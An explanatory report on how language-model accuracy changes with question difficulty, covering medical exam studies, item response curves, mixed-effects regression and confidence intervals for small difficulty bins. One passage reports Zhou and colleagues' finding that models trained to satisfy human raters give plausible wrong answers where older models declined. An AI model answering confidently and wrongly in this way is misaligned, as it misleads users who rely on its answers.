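| Aya Expanse 8B | 25.7% | 6.9% | 12.1% | 9.3% |

The study covers 27 combinations of model and reasoning setting. All 27 did better on the puzzles that everyone solved than on those that nobody solved. For 16 of them, accuracy fell at every step up in difficulty. For the other 11, including Aya Expanse 8B, it rose at some point before the hardest puzzles. All 11 were open models with 22 billion parameters or fewer.

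With maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol lost only five points over the first three groups and then 18 at the last step. Without the hardest puzzles, its curve would have looked almost flat. The labels are also rough because they rest on only three people. If 30% of Dutch speakers could solve a puzzle, there would still be about a one in three chance that none of the three did.

### Flat and rising curves

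*Assessing the Efficacy of Ortho GPT* (Pohlmann, Glienke and colleagues, 2025) reports that how difficult a question was for students made no difference to chatbot accuracy. The researchers gave six models 207 questions from German orthopaedics exams. About 180 students had answered each question. The models included ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Ortho GPT, a chatbot specialised in orthopaedics. For every model, the correlation between its success and the students' success was between −0.064 and 0.064. The researchers conclude that models approach questions differently from students.

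With 207 questions, a true correlation of 0.24 or more would rarely produce figures so close to zero, so the result conflicts with the other orthopaedic test and with the correlation of about 0.35 on the Polish exam. But it is weak evidence for a flat curve until someone rechecks the data, which look faulty. ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4o, released well over a year apart, have identical correlations and identical results in every comparison with another model. The researchers also report effect sizes (Cohen's *g*) of up to 10.9, though that measure cannot exceed 0.5.

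Among the larger tests, the closest result to a rising curve is the one Zhang and colleagues found for DeepSeek-R1 in ophthalmology, where its accuracy peaked partway up the difficulty scale and was lowest on the easiest questions. On the USMLE-style questions, which outnumber the ophthalmology ones by more than three to one, its accuracy fell by 30 points as difficulty rose. Both results could be correct, because the tests differ in subject and in how their questions were labeled, but it would be a mistake to describe DeepSeek-R1 as doing better on harder questions.

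### Why easy questions are not safe

A falling curve suggests that users should trust a chatbot on easy questions and check it on hard ones. Zhou and colleagues tested this idea in their 2024 study of 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results describe older models, but few studies have looked so closely at easy questions. The researchers chose five kinds of task and a measure of difficulty for each.

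| Task | What the model has to do | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the city is |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human judgements of difficulty |
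| Transforms | Reformat or edit a piece of information | Length of the texts and amount of change |

They then put all five measures on one scale from 0 to 100, using a survey in which people estimated how often an average person would fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, for example, and adding 24427 and 7120 scores 35. The scale therefore reflects expected difficulty, which may differ from how often people actually fail. The researchers asked each question in 15 wordings, collected about 4.2 million answers, and sorted the questions for each task into 30 groups by difficulty.

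Accuracy fell as difficulty rose for all the models, but no family had a range of easy questions that it answered without errors. The one exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. None of the LLaMA models reached 60% accuracy, even at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

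These findings are compatible because a model's accuracy can fall sharply as questions get harder and still be too low on easy questions to be safe. A model that drops from 80% on easy questions to 20% on hard ones still gets one easy question in five wrong.

Some errors also have little to do with difficulty. Suppose a model that read every question correctly would get 100% of easy questions, 80% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones right, but it misreads one question in 20 at every level and gets those wrong. Its accuracy would be 95%, 76% and 38%. Making the model better at harder problems would raise the last two figures, but the first would stay at 95% until someone fixed the misreading.

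Later work found similar failures in newer models. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues describe how OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy", when the answer was "yummy". They picked such examples by hand, which shows that these errors happen but not how often. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a study from Google DeepMind, found that models which solved well-known puzzles tended to fail on trivially easy versions of them. Their mistakes suggested that the models had memorised the originals.

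Accuracy on easy exam questions is now much higher, but models still make some errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed seven of the 437 easy questions on the Japanese exam, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 5% of the time on the Dutch puzzles that all three people solved. Kelly and colleagues found that even the best models of late 2026 get some elementary questions wrong. GPT-5.2's perfect score on the 20 easiest bioinformatics problems doesn't show that it always solves such problems, because a model that fails 14% of them would still get 20 in a row right about one time in 20.

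### When a model does not answer

Zhou and colleagues did not sort answers simply into right and wrong. They used a third category, avoidant, for replies that do not answer the question, such as a refusal, an admission of ignorance or irrelevant text. As with the questions that Prof. Valmed left blank, the way researchers score these replies can change the shape of a curve. Here are invented results for a cautious model on 100 questions at each level:

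| Invented data | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 60 | 35 |
| Avoidant | 0 | 25 | 60 |
| Incorrect | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Accuracy if avoidance counts as an error | 80% | 60% | 35% |
| Accuracy if avoidant replies are left out | 80% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Share of replies that are not incorrect | 80% | 85% | 95% |
| Accuracy if the model must guess among four options | 80% | 66% | 50% |

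Counting avoidant replies as errors shows how much the model can solve. If they are left out, accuracy shows how far to trust the answers the model does give. The share of replies that are either correct or avoidant, which Zhou and colleagues call prudence, matters most where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. Accuracy falls less steeply when the model is forced to guess, because some of its guesses on hard questions are right.

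The models that Zhou and colleagues tested rarely behaved this way. Avoidance did not generally increase with difficulty, and in GPT-4 it had almost disappeared. Developers had trained the newer models to follow instructions and satisfy human raters, and these models tended to give plausible wrong answers where older ones had given no usable answer. For a model that almost always answers, all the ways of scoring avoidance give nearly the same curve. The scoring method matters more when comparing a model that often declines to answer with one that rarely does, because their curves could differ even if both were able to answer exactly the same questions correctly.

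People leave far more answers blank than chatbots do. On the Dutch puzzles, van Noord and Voors examined the answers they had first marked wrong. One human participant had 79, of which 47 were blank, while GPT-5.6 Sol had 28, of which seven were blank. The model left these blank mostly because it kept returning to the same candidate words until it reached its limit on output length, not because it was being cautious.

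The medical tests each handled avoidance differently. Kirchberger scored any reply without one clear choice as wrong. The orthopaedic researchers told the models, "If you are unsure, pick one anyway". When Grok-4 refused six image questions on the Japanese exam, Liu and colleagues explained that the questions came from a medical licensing exam and asked again, so its score does not reflect those refusals.

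Liu and colleagues also marked answers wrong when a model picked several options for a question that allowed only one. GPT-5 made 12 of its 29 errors this way, and in all 12 the correct option was among those it picked. The exam's rules justify the marking, but these errors may reflect a misread instruction more than a gap in medical knowledge. If most of them were on difficult questions, they would explain much of the fall in GPT-5's curve.

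## How a difficulty curve is modelled

Grouping questions into easy, medium and hard gives only three points, and their positions depend on where researchers set the cut-points. Fitting a smooth curve to all the answers avoids both problems. Researchers usually use the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near 100% accuracy on very easy questions to near zero on very hard ones.

### Ability, difficulty and slope

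The curve is easiest to build from the odds. A model that gets 80% of questions right has odds of 4, and one that gets half right has odds of 1. Suppose that every extra unit of difficulty divides a model's odds by the same factor. The logarithm of the odds then falls in a straight line as difficulty rises:

log odds = a(θ − b)

Here b is the difficulty of the question, θ (theta) is the ability of the model, and a is the slope. Converting log odds back into a probability gives the logistic curve:

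P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance of a correct answer, and exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Ability and difficulty share one scale. When a question's difficulty equals the model's ability, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The slope sets how sharply the curve falls at that point. With a slope of 1, accuracy drops from 73% one unit below the model's ability to 27% one unit above it. With a slope of 2, it drops from 88% to 12%. In Kirchberger's results on the German exam, a 42% cut in the odds per level is a slope of 0.54, and a 48% cut is a slope of 0.65.

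Item response theory usually plots a curve for a single question, with the test taker's ability on the horizontal axis. A difficulty curve instead holds the model fixed and varies the difficulty. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo call it an agent characteristic curve. Psychologists draw the same curve for people and expect it to fall. *Identifying person misfit using the person backward stepwise reliability curve (PBRC)* treats an irregular curve as a likely sign of inattention or cheating.

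METR (2026) uses the logistic curve for AI agents, with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty. A system's ability is then its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.

An ability estimated from a curve need not change with the mix of easy and hard questions, as a total score does. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated questions by how much they demand of various abilities and fitted a curve for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct on about 3,800 questions that mainly tested knowledge of natural science. The model got 62% right overall, and its curve passed through 50% at a demand level of 4.3, which is the estimate of its ability. Counting each of the 699 hardest questions 500 times would have lowered its total score to below 40%, but its accuracy at each level, and therefore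 its estimated ability, would have stayed the same.

On a multiple-choice test the curve should not fall to zero, because blind guessing gets some answers right. The three-parameter logistic model adds a guessing floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets the accuracy floor, c, to one divided by the number of options, which is 25% for four options. Hernández-Orallo (2013) explains in *Complexity distribution of agent policies* that when difficulty equals ability, accuracy is halfway between this floor and 100%. With four options that is 62.5%, so a model that scores 50% is answering questions whose difficulty exceeds its ability.

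The real floor can differ from 25%. A chatbot that can always rule out two of the four options has a floor of 50%, while one that often picks a plausible wrong option can score below chance. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimated a floor for each problem in a school maths set, separately for several languages. The floors were moderately correlated between languages, at 0.35 on average. The problems require a numerical answer and offer no options, so a fitted floor can reflect something other than blind guessing.

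### When curves cross

If two models have the same slope, their curves cannot cross. The gap between their log odds of a correct answer is a(θ₁ − θ₂), where a is the slope and θ₁ and θ₂ are the models' abilities. This gap does not depend on difficulty, so the more able model leads by the same amount in log odds on every question. The curves also stay in the same order if both have the same guessing floor, or if each question has its own positive slope that is the same for both models.

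Curves can cross if the models have different slopes. Here are two invented models on a test with equal numbers of questions at five difficulty levels and no guessing:

| Invented data | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow model (slope 0.5, ability 1.89) | 87.5% | 80.9% | 72.0% | 60.9% | 48.6% | 70% |
| Steep model (slope 2, ability 1.02) | 99.8% | 98.3% | 88.5% | 51.0% | 12.3% | 70% |

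The curves cross at a difficulty of 0.73, where both models get about 64% right. The models have equal totals but different abilities, and which one looks more able depends on the accuracy required. The shallow model still gets half the questions right at a difficulty of 1.89, compared with 1.02 for the steep model. But someone who needs 80% accuracy can use the steep model up to a difficulty of 0.33 and the shallow one only up to −0.88.

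Any two logistic curves with different slopes cross somewhere, but the crossing may be far outside the range of the test. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, similarly note that if two groups' results follow bell curves with different spreads, their cumulative curves must cross, but a crossing far out in the tails is unlikely to mean anything. A difference in slope therefore doesn't show that the weaker model overtakes the stronger one on any real question.

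Curves can also cross when the questions draw on more than one ability. Suppose model A has an ability of 3 in recalling facts and 0 in calculation, model B has 1 in recall and 2 in calculation, and every slope is 1. Suppose also that the easy questions test recall at difficulty 0 and the hard ones test calculation at difficulty 2. Model A then gets 95% of the easy questions and 12% of the hard ones right, while model B gets 73% and 50%. The curves cross even though neither model does better on harder questions of the same kind.

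Some researchers score models on several scales. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) instead gives every model and every question a position on a kind of map. The log odds of a correct answer depend on the distance between the model and the question, as well as on the model's overall ability and the question's difficulty, so two models of equal ability can succeed on different questions.

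It is hard to tell how much slopes differ between real systems. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo fitted curves with a shared slope to programs that play video games, but when they plotted the programs' actual results by difficulty, some curves fell more sharply than others. They read a steep curve as a sign of generality, consistent with their pocket calculator comparison. However, some of their difficulty bins may have held as few as ten games, so part of the variation could be chance.

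METR compared a shared slope with separate slopes by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The curve with one slope for all systems predicted best. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures. The true slopes may still differ, but about 230 tasks were too few to estimate a separate slope for each system well enough to improve predictions, and many of the exam tests are no larger.

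### Points and odds can disagree

Whether two models' curves diverge can depend on the scale. Suppose one model falls from 98% on easy questions to 90% on hard ones, while another falls from 60% to 44%. The second model loses twice as many percentage points, 16 against 8. But the first model's odds of a correct answer fall from 49 to 9, a factor of 5.4, while the second's fall from 1.5 to 0.79, a factor of 1.9. The first model therefore has the steeper logistic slope. If the second model had the same slope, it would have fallen from 60% to 22%.

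Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if it disappears on another scale. In their example, from a study of lung cancer, smokers had 21.7 times the risk of people with neither risk factor, people with heavy asbestos exposure had 10.2 times the risk, and people with both had 43.1 times. Adding the two extra risks predicts a figure of 30.9 for people with both, while multiplying the two figures predicts 221.3. The observed 43.1 was significantly below the product but compatible with the sum, so the data show an interaction on the multiplicative scale and no clear interaction on the additive scale.

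A crossing, by contrast, remains on any scale that keeps higher accuracy above lower. If A leads on easy questions and B on hard ones, this is true whether accuracy is measured in percentage points or odds.

On the USMLE-style test, how much the gap between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 widens with difficulty depends on the scale. In percentage points, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell about twice as much as GPT-4o's from easy to hard questions. The odds of a correct answer fell 5.1-fold for GPT-4o and 8.0-fold for DeepSeek-R1, a ratio of 1.55. A rough 95% margin of error for that ratio runs from 0.8 to 3.1, which includes 1, so the two models could have the same slope and differ only in ability.

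The right scale depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hospital choosing between the two chatbots cares about the number of wrong answers, so it should compare their accuracy in percentage points. Someone who claims that difficulty affects one model more than the other needs to specify the scale, and the data alone rarely show which scale is more natural.

### How floors and ceilings flatten curves

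A logistic curve is steepest in the middle, so a model near the top or bottom of the accuracy range loses few points as questions get harder. In this invented example, three models each have a slope of 1 and answer questions with four options. The difficulty is 0 for easy questions and 2 for hard ones.

| Model's ability | Easy | Hard | Fall in points | Fall in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 96.4% | 3 | 7.3-fold |
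| 1 | 79.8% | 45.2% | 35 | 4.8-fold |
| −2 | 33.9% | 26.3% | 8 | 1.4-fold |

Measured in percentage points, difficulty seems to have little effect on the strongest and weakest models, because the strongest is already near 100% and the weakest is mostly guessing. Converting accuracy to odds corrects for the ceiling but not for the guessing floor. Without guessing, the odds of a correct answer would have fallen 7.4-fold for all three models. A logistic regression that leaves out the guessing floor would therefore find a shallower slope for weaker models, which researchers could mistake for a real interaction between model strength and difficulty.

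Researchers can remove most of this effect by including c in the fitted curve. With bin averages, they can also subtract c from the accuracy and divide by 1 − c, which turns the weakest model's 33.9% and 26.3% into 11.9% and 1.8%. The correction depends on choosing an accurate value for c, and accuracy close to the floor still provides very little information about ability.

A model's accuracy can also have a ceiling below 100%, such as 95% if it misreads one question in 20. A less able model that never misreads would score higher on the easiest questions and lower on harder ones, so a ceiling can make curves cross even when the slopes are equal.

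The ordinary logistic curve has no such ceiling, so it predicts almost certain success on very easy questions, and a few failures there can flatten the whole curve. METR showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, by changing the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its estimated 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the failures on short tasks, the fitted curve fell more steeply, which also nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

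As one remedy, METR multiplied the predicted success rate by 0.995 to allow for one unexplained failure in 200. It based this figure loosely on research into how often people make mistakes on trivial tasks. On exams too, a few misread easy questions can make a model's slope look shallower than it is.

### A regression in place of bins

To compare two chatbots directly, researchers can put all their answers into one logistic regression:

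log odds = β₀ + β₁M + β₂D + β₃MD + u

M is 0 for answers from chatbot A and 1 for answers from chatbot B. D is the difficulty of the question, and u is an adjustment for the individual question. The regression estimates the β coefficients from the data.

The invented chatbots from the first section of the report show what the coefficients mean. A scored 90%, 70% and 50% on easy, medium and hard questions, and B scored 60%, 70% and 80%. Setting D to −1, 0 and 1 for the three levels, and leaving out u for simplicity, gives these values:

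| Coefficient | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | A's log odds on a medium question | 0.99 |
| β₁ | B's lead over A on a medium question | −0.11 |
| β₂ | Change in A's log odds for each step up in difficulty | −1.05 |
| β₃ | B's change for each step minus A's change | 1.54 |

Each step up in difficulty cuts A's odds by 65%. B's log odds change by −1.05 + 1.54 = 0.49, so its odds rise by 63%. If the curves diverge on the log-odds scale, the interaction coefficient, β₃, is not zero. The coefficient β₁ is B's lead only where D is zero, though it is easy to misread as B's overall lead. On easy questions, B is far behind A, with a log-odds difference of −0.11 − 1.54 = −1.65.

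With real data, D can be a continuous measure, such as the share of examinees who got the question wrong. The regression then needs no cut-points, and a question that 51% of examinees missed counts as only slightly harder than one that 49% missed.

The adjustment u is necessary because questions with the same difficulty label are not equally hard for chatbots, as the Polish exam showed. Statisticians call u a random effect because the regression treats the adjustments as random draws from a bell curve and estimates how widely they spread. If both chatbots miss a question labelled easy, the regression can attribute the misses to the question rather than to either chatbot. A logistic regression that combines random effects with ordinary coefficients is called a mixed-effects logistic regression. In the statistical software R, its formula is `correct ~ model * difficulty + (1 | item)`.

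In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) measured how much the question-level adjustment helps. Six small models answered the same 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. With a random effect for each subject but not for each question, the standard error of the difference between two models was 0.0157. Adding a random effect for each question reduced it to 0.0130. The regression used plain accuracy and had no difficulty term. Mandujano Reyes advises checking right-or-wrong scores with another method, such as the logistic version.

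With the random effect included, the slope describes how a chatbot's odds change with difficulty on a typical question. This curve is steeper than the curve of average accuracy, which falls more gradually because some questions are much easier than their label suggests and others much harder. If u has a standard deviation of 2, a slope of 1 in the model corresponds to a slope of about 0.65 in the averages. A slope from a mixed-effects regression is therefore not comparable with one estimated from bin averages.

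When there are many models, estimating a separate interaction coefficient for each becomes unreliable. *DEPART* (2026), a study of seven models across 54 languages, instead uses random slopes, which pull each model's slope towards the average unless the data strongly support a difference. METR applied a similar pull to its time-horizon curves and found that predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, so it adopted a single shared slope.

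Two slopes may differ even when β₃ is not significant. In *Beyond the Bubble*, an experiment with human test takers, the interaction between group and question type was far from significant (p = 0.85). Yet for one type of question, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' odds ran from 0.79 to 1.79, so a fairly large difference remained possible. The same caution applies to the orthopaedic study's interaction test (p = 0.41). Researchers should report β₃ with its margin of error, so that readers can see how large a difference between the slopes is compatible with the data.

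### Shapes the regression misses

The regression treats each model's log odds of a correct answer as a linear function of difficulty, so every fitted curve rises throughout, falls throughout or stays flat. It therefore can't reproduce GPT-4's V-shaped pattern in the ophthalmology test, where accuracy was 80.4% on easy questions, 65.3% on medium and 75.8% on hard. With equal numbers of questions at each level, the fitted values would be about 76.1%, 73.9% and 71.5%, overstating accuracy on medium questions by nearly nine points.

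A straight line can also hide a flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian found that software tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the time people take. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, the same for every system, that can level off but not reverse direction. It predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 measures, and much of the gain came from systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. A tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

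A curve with a peak needs a different equation. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) multiply a rising logistic curve by a falling one to get a hill. They designed this equation for tendencies such as risk aversion, where too little and too much both lead to wrong choices, not for difficulty. It could also describe the accuracy of a model like GPT-o3, which peaked at the middle level in ophthalmology, but three difficulty levels are too few to fit it.

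A simpler option is to enter the difficulty levels in the regression as separate categories, which lets accuracy rise or fall from one level to the next. This brings back the bins, so each coefficient again depends on the questions in only one or two of them. METR also tried a local regression, which fits a separate short line around each point and can bend either way. It predicted unseen tasks about as well as most of the logistic curves did.

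## What a bin with few questions can show

Suppose a chatbot can answer 80% of the hard questions in a field, and researchers test it on five of the field's hard questions, picked at random. It will get all five right about 33% of the time, four right 41% of the time, and three or fewer right 26% of the time. Its difficulty curve could end at 100% or at 60%, depending on which questions the researchers picked.

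The standard error measures the typical distance between the accuracy on a sample of questions and the true accuracy:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 18 percentage points for a bin with five questions, 9 with 20 and 4 with 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

A reader who only wants to know how a chatbot did on those five questions can ignore this kind of error. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". It notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim that a chatbot is good at hard questions is about its generalized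 accuracy.

### Error bars for four or five questions

Researchers usually express sampling error as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should capture the true accuracy in 95% of repeated samples. The simplest method extends the range 1.96 standard errors above and below the measured accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for language-model tests, and it works well with a thousand questions.

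The usual 95% confidence interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when a bin has only a few questions. If a chatbot gets all four questions in a bin right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, as though four correct answers proved that the chatbot never fails. If it gets three out of five right, the interval extends to 103%.

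The exact method, also called Clopper–Pearson, avoids both problems. For four correct answers out of four, the lower end of its interval is the true accuracy at which a chatbot would get all four right 2.5% of the time. That accuracy is 39.8%, because 0.398⁴ is about 0.025, so the interval runs from about 40% to 100%.

| Score | Simple method | Exact method | Wilson method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 1% to 99% | 7% to 93% | 15% to 85% |
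| 3 of 5 | 17% to 103% | 15% to 95% | 23% to 88% |
| 4 of 4 | 100% to 100% | 40% to 100% | 51% to 100% |
| 16 of 20 | 62% to 98% | 56% to 94% | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 72% to 88% | 71% to 87% | 71% to 87% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared such methods on simulated tests where they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the simple method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. They prefer the Wilson method or a Bayesian interval to the exact method, which guarantees at least 95% coverage but usually gives wider intervals than necessary. The choice among these better methods makes little practical difference for a bin of four or five questions. With any of them, a perfect score on four questions is compatible with a chatbot that fails nearly half of all hard questions.

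A test with computer-generated questions can avoid the problem, because researchers can make as many as they need. Exam questions written by specialists are much harder to get. *CogniLoad* (2025), a paper that uses generated logic puzzles, plots a 90% Wilson interval around each point on its curves. The intervals are narrow enough for the researchers to treat a U-shape in their results as real.

### Five hard questions on multiple sclerosis

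The multiple sclerosis test has 33 easy questions, 15 medium and 5 hard. Inojosa and colleagues used it to test GPT-4o, Prof. Valmed and MS RAG, a version of GPT-4o that could search teaching material on the disease. They also report the average scores of 28 postgraduate students.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 of 33 (82%) | 13 of 15 (87%) | 3 of 5 |
| MS RAG | 30 of 33 (91%) | 12 of 15 (80%) | 4 of 5 |
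| Prof. Valmed | 28 of 31 (90%) | 10 of 11 (91%) | 4 of 4 |
| Students | 96% | 71% | 24% |

Prof. Valmed leads GPT-4o by 9 percentage points on easy questions, 4 on medium ones and 40 on hard ones, so the curves appear to diverge sharply at the end.

The gap on hard questions is weak evidence that the two systems differ. They gave nine answers to hard questions in total, and two were wrong, both from GPT-4o. If the systems were equally good, the two errors would be equally likely to fall on any of the 36 possible pairs of answers. Both errors fall on GPT-4o's five answers in 10 of those pairs, and on Prof. Valmed's four answers in 6. Fisher's exact test adds up every outcome that is no more likely than the observed one, which here means these two, so p = 16/36, or 0.44. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven nearly half the time.

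GPT-4o would have had to miss at least four of its five hard questions for p to be below 0.05. Its own drop in accuracy, from 82% on easy questions to 60% on hard ones, is not significant either (p = 0.28).

Fisher's test also treats the nine answers as if they came from nine different questions, although both systems faced the same five. McNemar's test accounts for the shared questions by counting only those that one system got right and the other got wrong. With five shared questions, the exact version of this test cannot reach significance. Even if one system got all five right and the other got all five wrong, the p-value would be 0.0625, the same as the 1-in-16 chance that five coin tosses all land the same way.

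The comparison with students has a different weakness. Inojosa and colleagues sorted the questions by these same students' results, so the students' curve had to fall steeply. Any system whose errors don't closely follow the students' errors will do worse than the students on questions they found easy and better on questions they found hard. The researchers report that students did best on easy questions while the chatbots tended to do better on medium and hard ones, and they suggest that chatbots may be particularly useful for difficult tasks. But this pattern reflects how they sorted the questions, so it shows very little about the chatbots.

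### Blank answers in the denominator

As noted earlier, Prof. Valmed's curve stops rising if its seven blank answers count as errors. Inojosa and colleagues don't list the blanks by difficulty, but they can be worked out from the percentages. With at most 33 easy questions and seven blanks, only 28 correct out of 31 gives 90.3%. Among the medium questions, only 10 out of 11 gives 90.9%. The hard score is four out of four. Prof. Valmed therefore left two easy questions, four medium questions and one hard question blank, which matches the reported total of seven.

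The researchers argue that marking blanks as errors would penalise a safety mechanism for working as intended. That is a fair reason to report accuracy on answered questions, but it can't apply to all seven blanks. Two of them must be the questions that required reading an image, which the researchers did not give to Prof. Valmed because it accepts only text.

A reader can put limits on the damage by counting the blanks first as all wrong and then as all right:

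| Prof. Valmed | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks left out | 90% | 91% | 100% |
| Blanks all wrong | 85% | 67% | 80% |
| Blanks all right | 91% | 93% | 100% |

The medium score alone can move by 27 points, more than any gap between the three systems on easy or medium questions. Sampling error would add to this uncertainty. A better comparison would score all three systems on the 46 questions that Prof. Valmed answered, but that requires item-level results, which the researchers share only on request.

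### When one fall is significant and another is not

The shoulder and elbow test has 33 easy questions, 13 moderate and 4 hard. Fares and colleagues report slightly inconsistent results for the hard ones. Their text lists GPT-4 twice, once with two correct answers and once with one. Their table gives two to GPT-4 and one to GPT-4o. The table's counts fit the reported average of 40% across the five chatbots, or 8 correct answers out of 20. The table also gives GPT-4o 50% on the moderate questions, which is impossible with 13 questions. GPT-4o's total of 37 correct answers implies that it got seven of the moderate questions right.

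GPT-4o falls from 29 out of 33 on easy questions to 1 out of 4 on hard ones, a significant drop by Fisher's test (p = 0.016). GPT-4 falls from 27 out of 33 to 2 out of 4, which is not significant (p = 0.20). These results don't establish that difficulty hurts GPT-4o but not GPT-4, because the two models differ by only one correct answer on the hard questions.

GPT-4o and GPT-4 differ by only one hard question. If GPT-4o had answered one more correctly, its p-value would have been 0.12. Testing the claim requires a test of the interaction, which is the difference between the two models' falls in accuracy. GPT-4o fell by 63 points and GPT-4 by 32. That 31-point difference has a margin of error of about ±67 points, and a rough test on the log-odds scale gives p = 0.35.

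The same problem arises when researchers compare two models' scores bin by bin. In *Artificial intelligence in medical education*, ChatGPT 4.0 beat ChatGPT 3.5 by 28 points on easy questions (p = 0.023) and by 33 points on difficult ones (p = 0.061), so only the smaller lead was significant. On the 25 easy questions, the two models disagreed seven times, and ChatGPT 4.0 was right every time. On the 24 difficult ones, they disagreed 14 times, and ChatGPT 4.0 was right in 11 of them. The easy result was significant under McNemar's test, despite the smaller lead, because the disagreements were more one-sided. The two leads differ by 5 points, give or take 33, so these results provide almost no evidence about whether the gap changes with difficulty.

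Adding easy questions to the shoulder and elbow test would barely help, because the precision of a comparison between two bins depends mostly on the smaller one. A bin of 33 questions and a bin of 4 give about the same precision as two bins of 7, and even an unlimited number of extra easy questions would give no more precision than two bins of 8.

Fares and colleagues found that the chatbots as a group did significantly worse on hard questions than on easy ones (p = 0.012). You get this p-value if you count each chatbot's percentage as one observation, which gives five observations per bin. That tests whether other chatbots would also do worse on these four hard questions, but it can't show whether the same chatbots would do worse on other hard questions, because it doesn't account for the choice of the four.

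The same study includes only three questions on adhesive capsulitis, or frozen shoulder. Four chatbots each got one right and Gemini got none. Fares and colleagues found these scores significantly worse than those on three other topics, and suggested that the published literature on the condition may be of poor quality. Three badly worded or unusually hard questions would explain the scores just as well.

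### A real fall that the researchers missed

A bin with few questions can still show an effect. In *Comparative Performance of ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT4*, Patel, Fleischer and colleagues (2024) gave both chatbots 93 text questions on rhinology, the study of the nose and sinuses. The questions came from a site that rates their difficulty.

| | Easy (39) | Moderate (31) | Hard (23) | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
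| GPT-4 | 38 (97%) | 28 (90%) | 11 (48%) | 0.099 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 23 (59%) | 14 (45%) | 5 (22%) | 0.109 |

The researchers describe both falls in accuracy as trends that were not statistically significant. That is hard to believe for GPT-4, which missed 1 of 39 easy questions and 12 of 23 hard ones.

They used a chi-square test, which compares the counts in each bin with the counts expected if accuracy were the same everywhere. GPT-4 got 77 of the 93 questions right, so equal accuracy would mean about 32, 26 and 19 right answers in the three bins, and about 7, 5 and 4 wrong ones. For each of these six counts, the test squares the difference between observed and expected and divides it by the expected count. The results add up to 26.8, which gives a p-value of about 0.0000015. The same calculation for ChatGPT 3.5 gives 8.1 and p = 0.017.

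The calculation gives exactly the published p-values if it includes only the correct answers. The sum for GPT-4 then drops to 4.6 and its p-value rises to 0.099, while ChatGPT 3.5's p-value comes to 0.109. Leaving out the wrong answers distorts the result most for a strong model, which is expected to make few errors. Twelve errors is three times the expected 4, while 11 correct answers is a moderate shortfall from the expected 19.

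Patel and colleagues also write that GPT-4 got 80 questions right, three more than their table shows. Even if all three extra correct answers belong in the hard bin, p is about 0.0002. Both falls are real, but a reader who trusted the published p-values would have had the opposite impression.

### Using the order of the bins

The chi-square test ignores the order of the easy, moderate and hard bins. A trend test, such as the Cochran–Armitage test, uses that order by scoring the bins 0, 1 and 2 and testing whether accuracy falls as difficulty rises by more than chance would explain. For ChatGPT 3.5 on the rhinology questions, p is 0.017 with the chi-square test and 0.005 with the trend test.

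The test can also be used when accuracy rises with difficulty. Prof. Valmed made four errors, three on easy questions and one on a medium question. If four errors were scattered at random over the 46 questions it answered, a rise at least this steep would appear about half the time.

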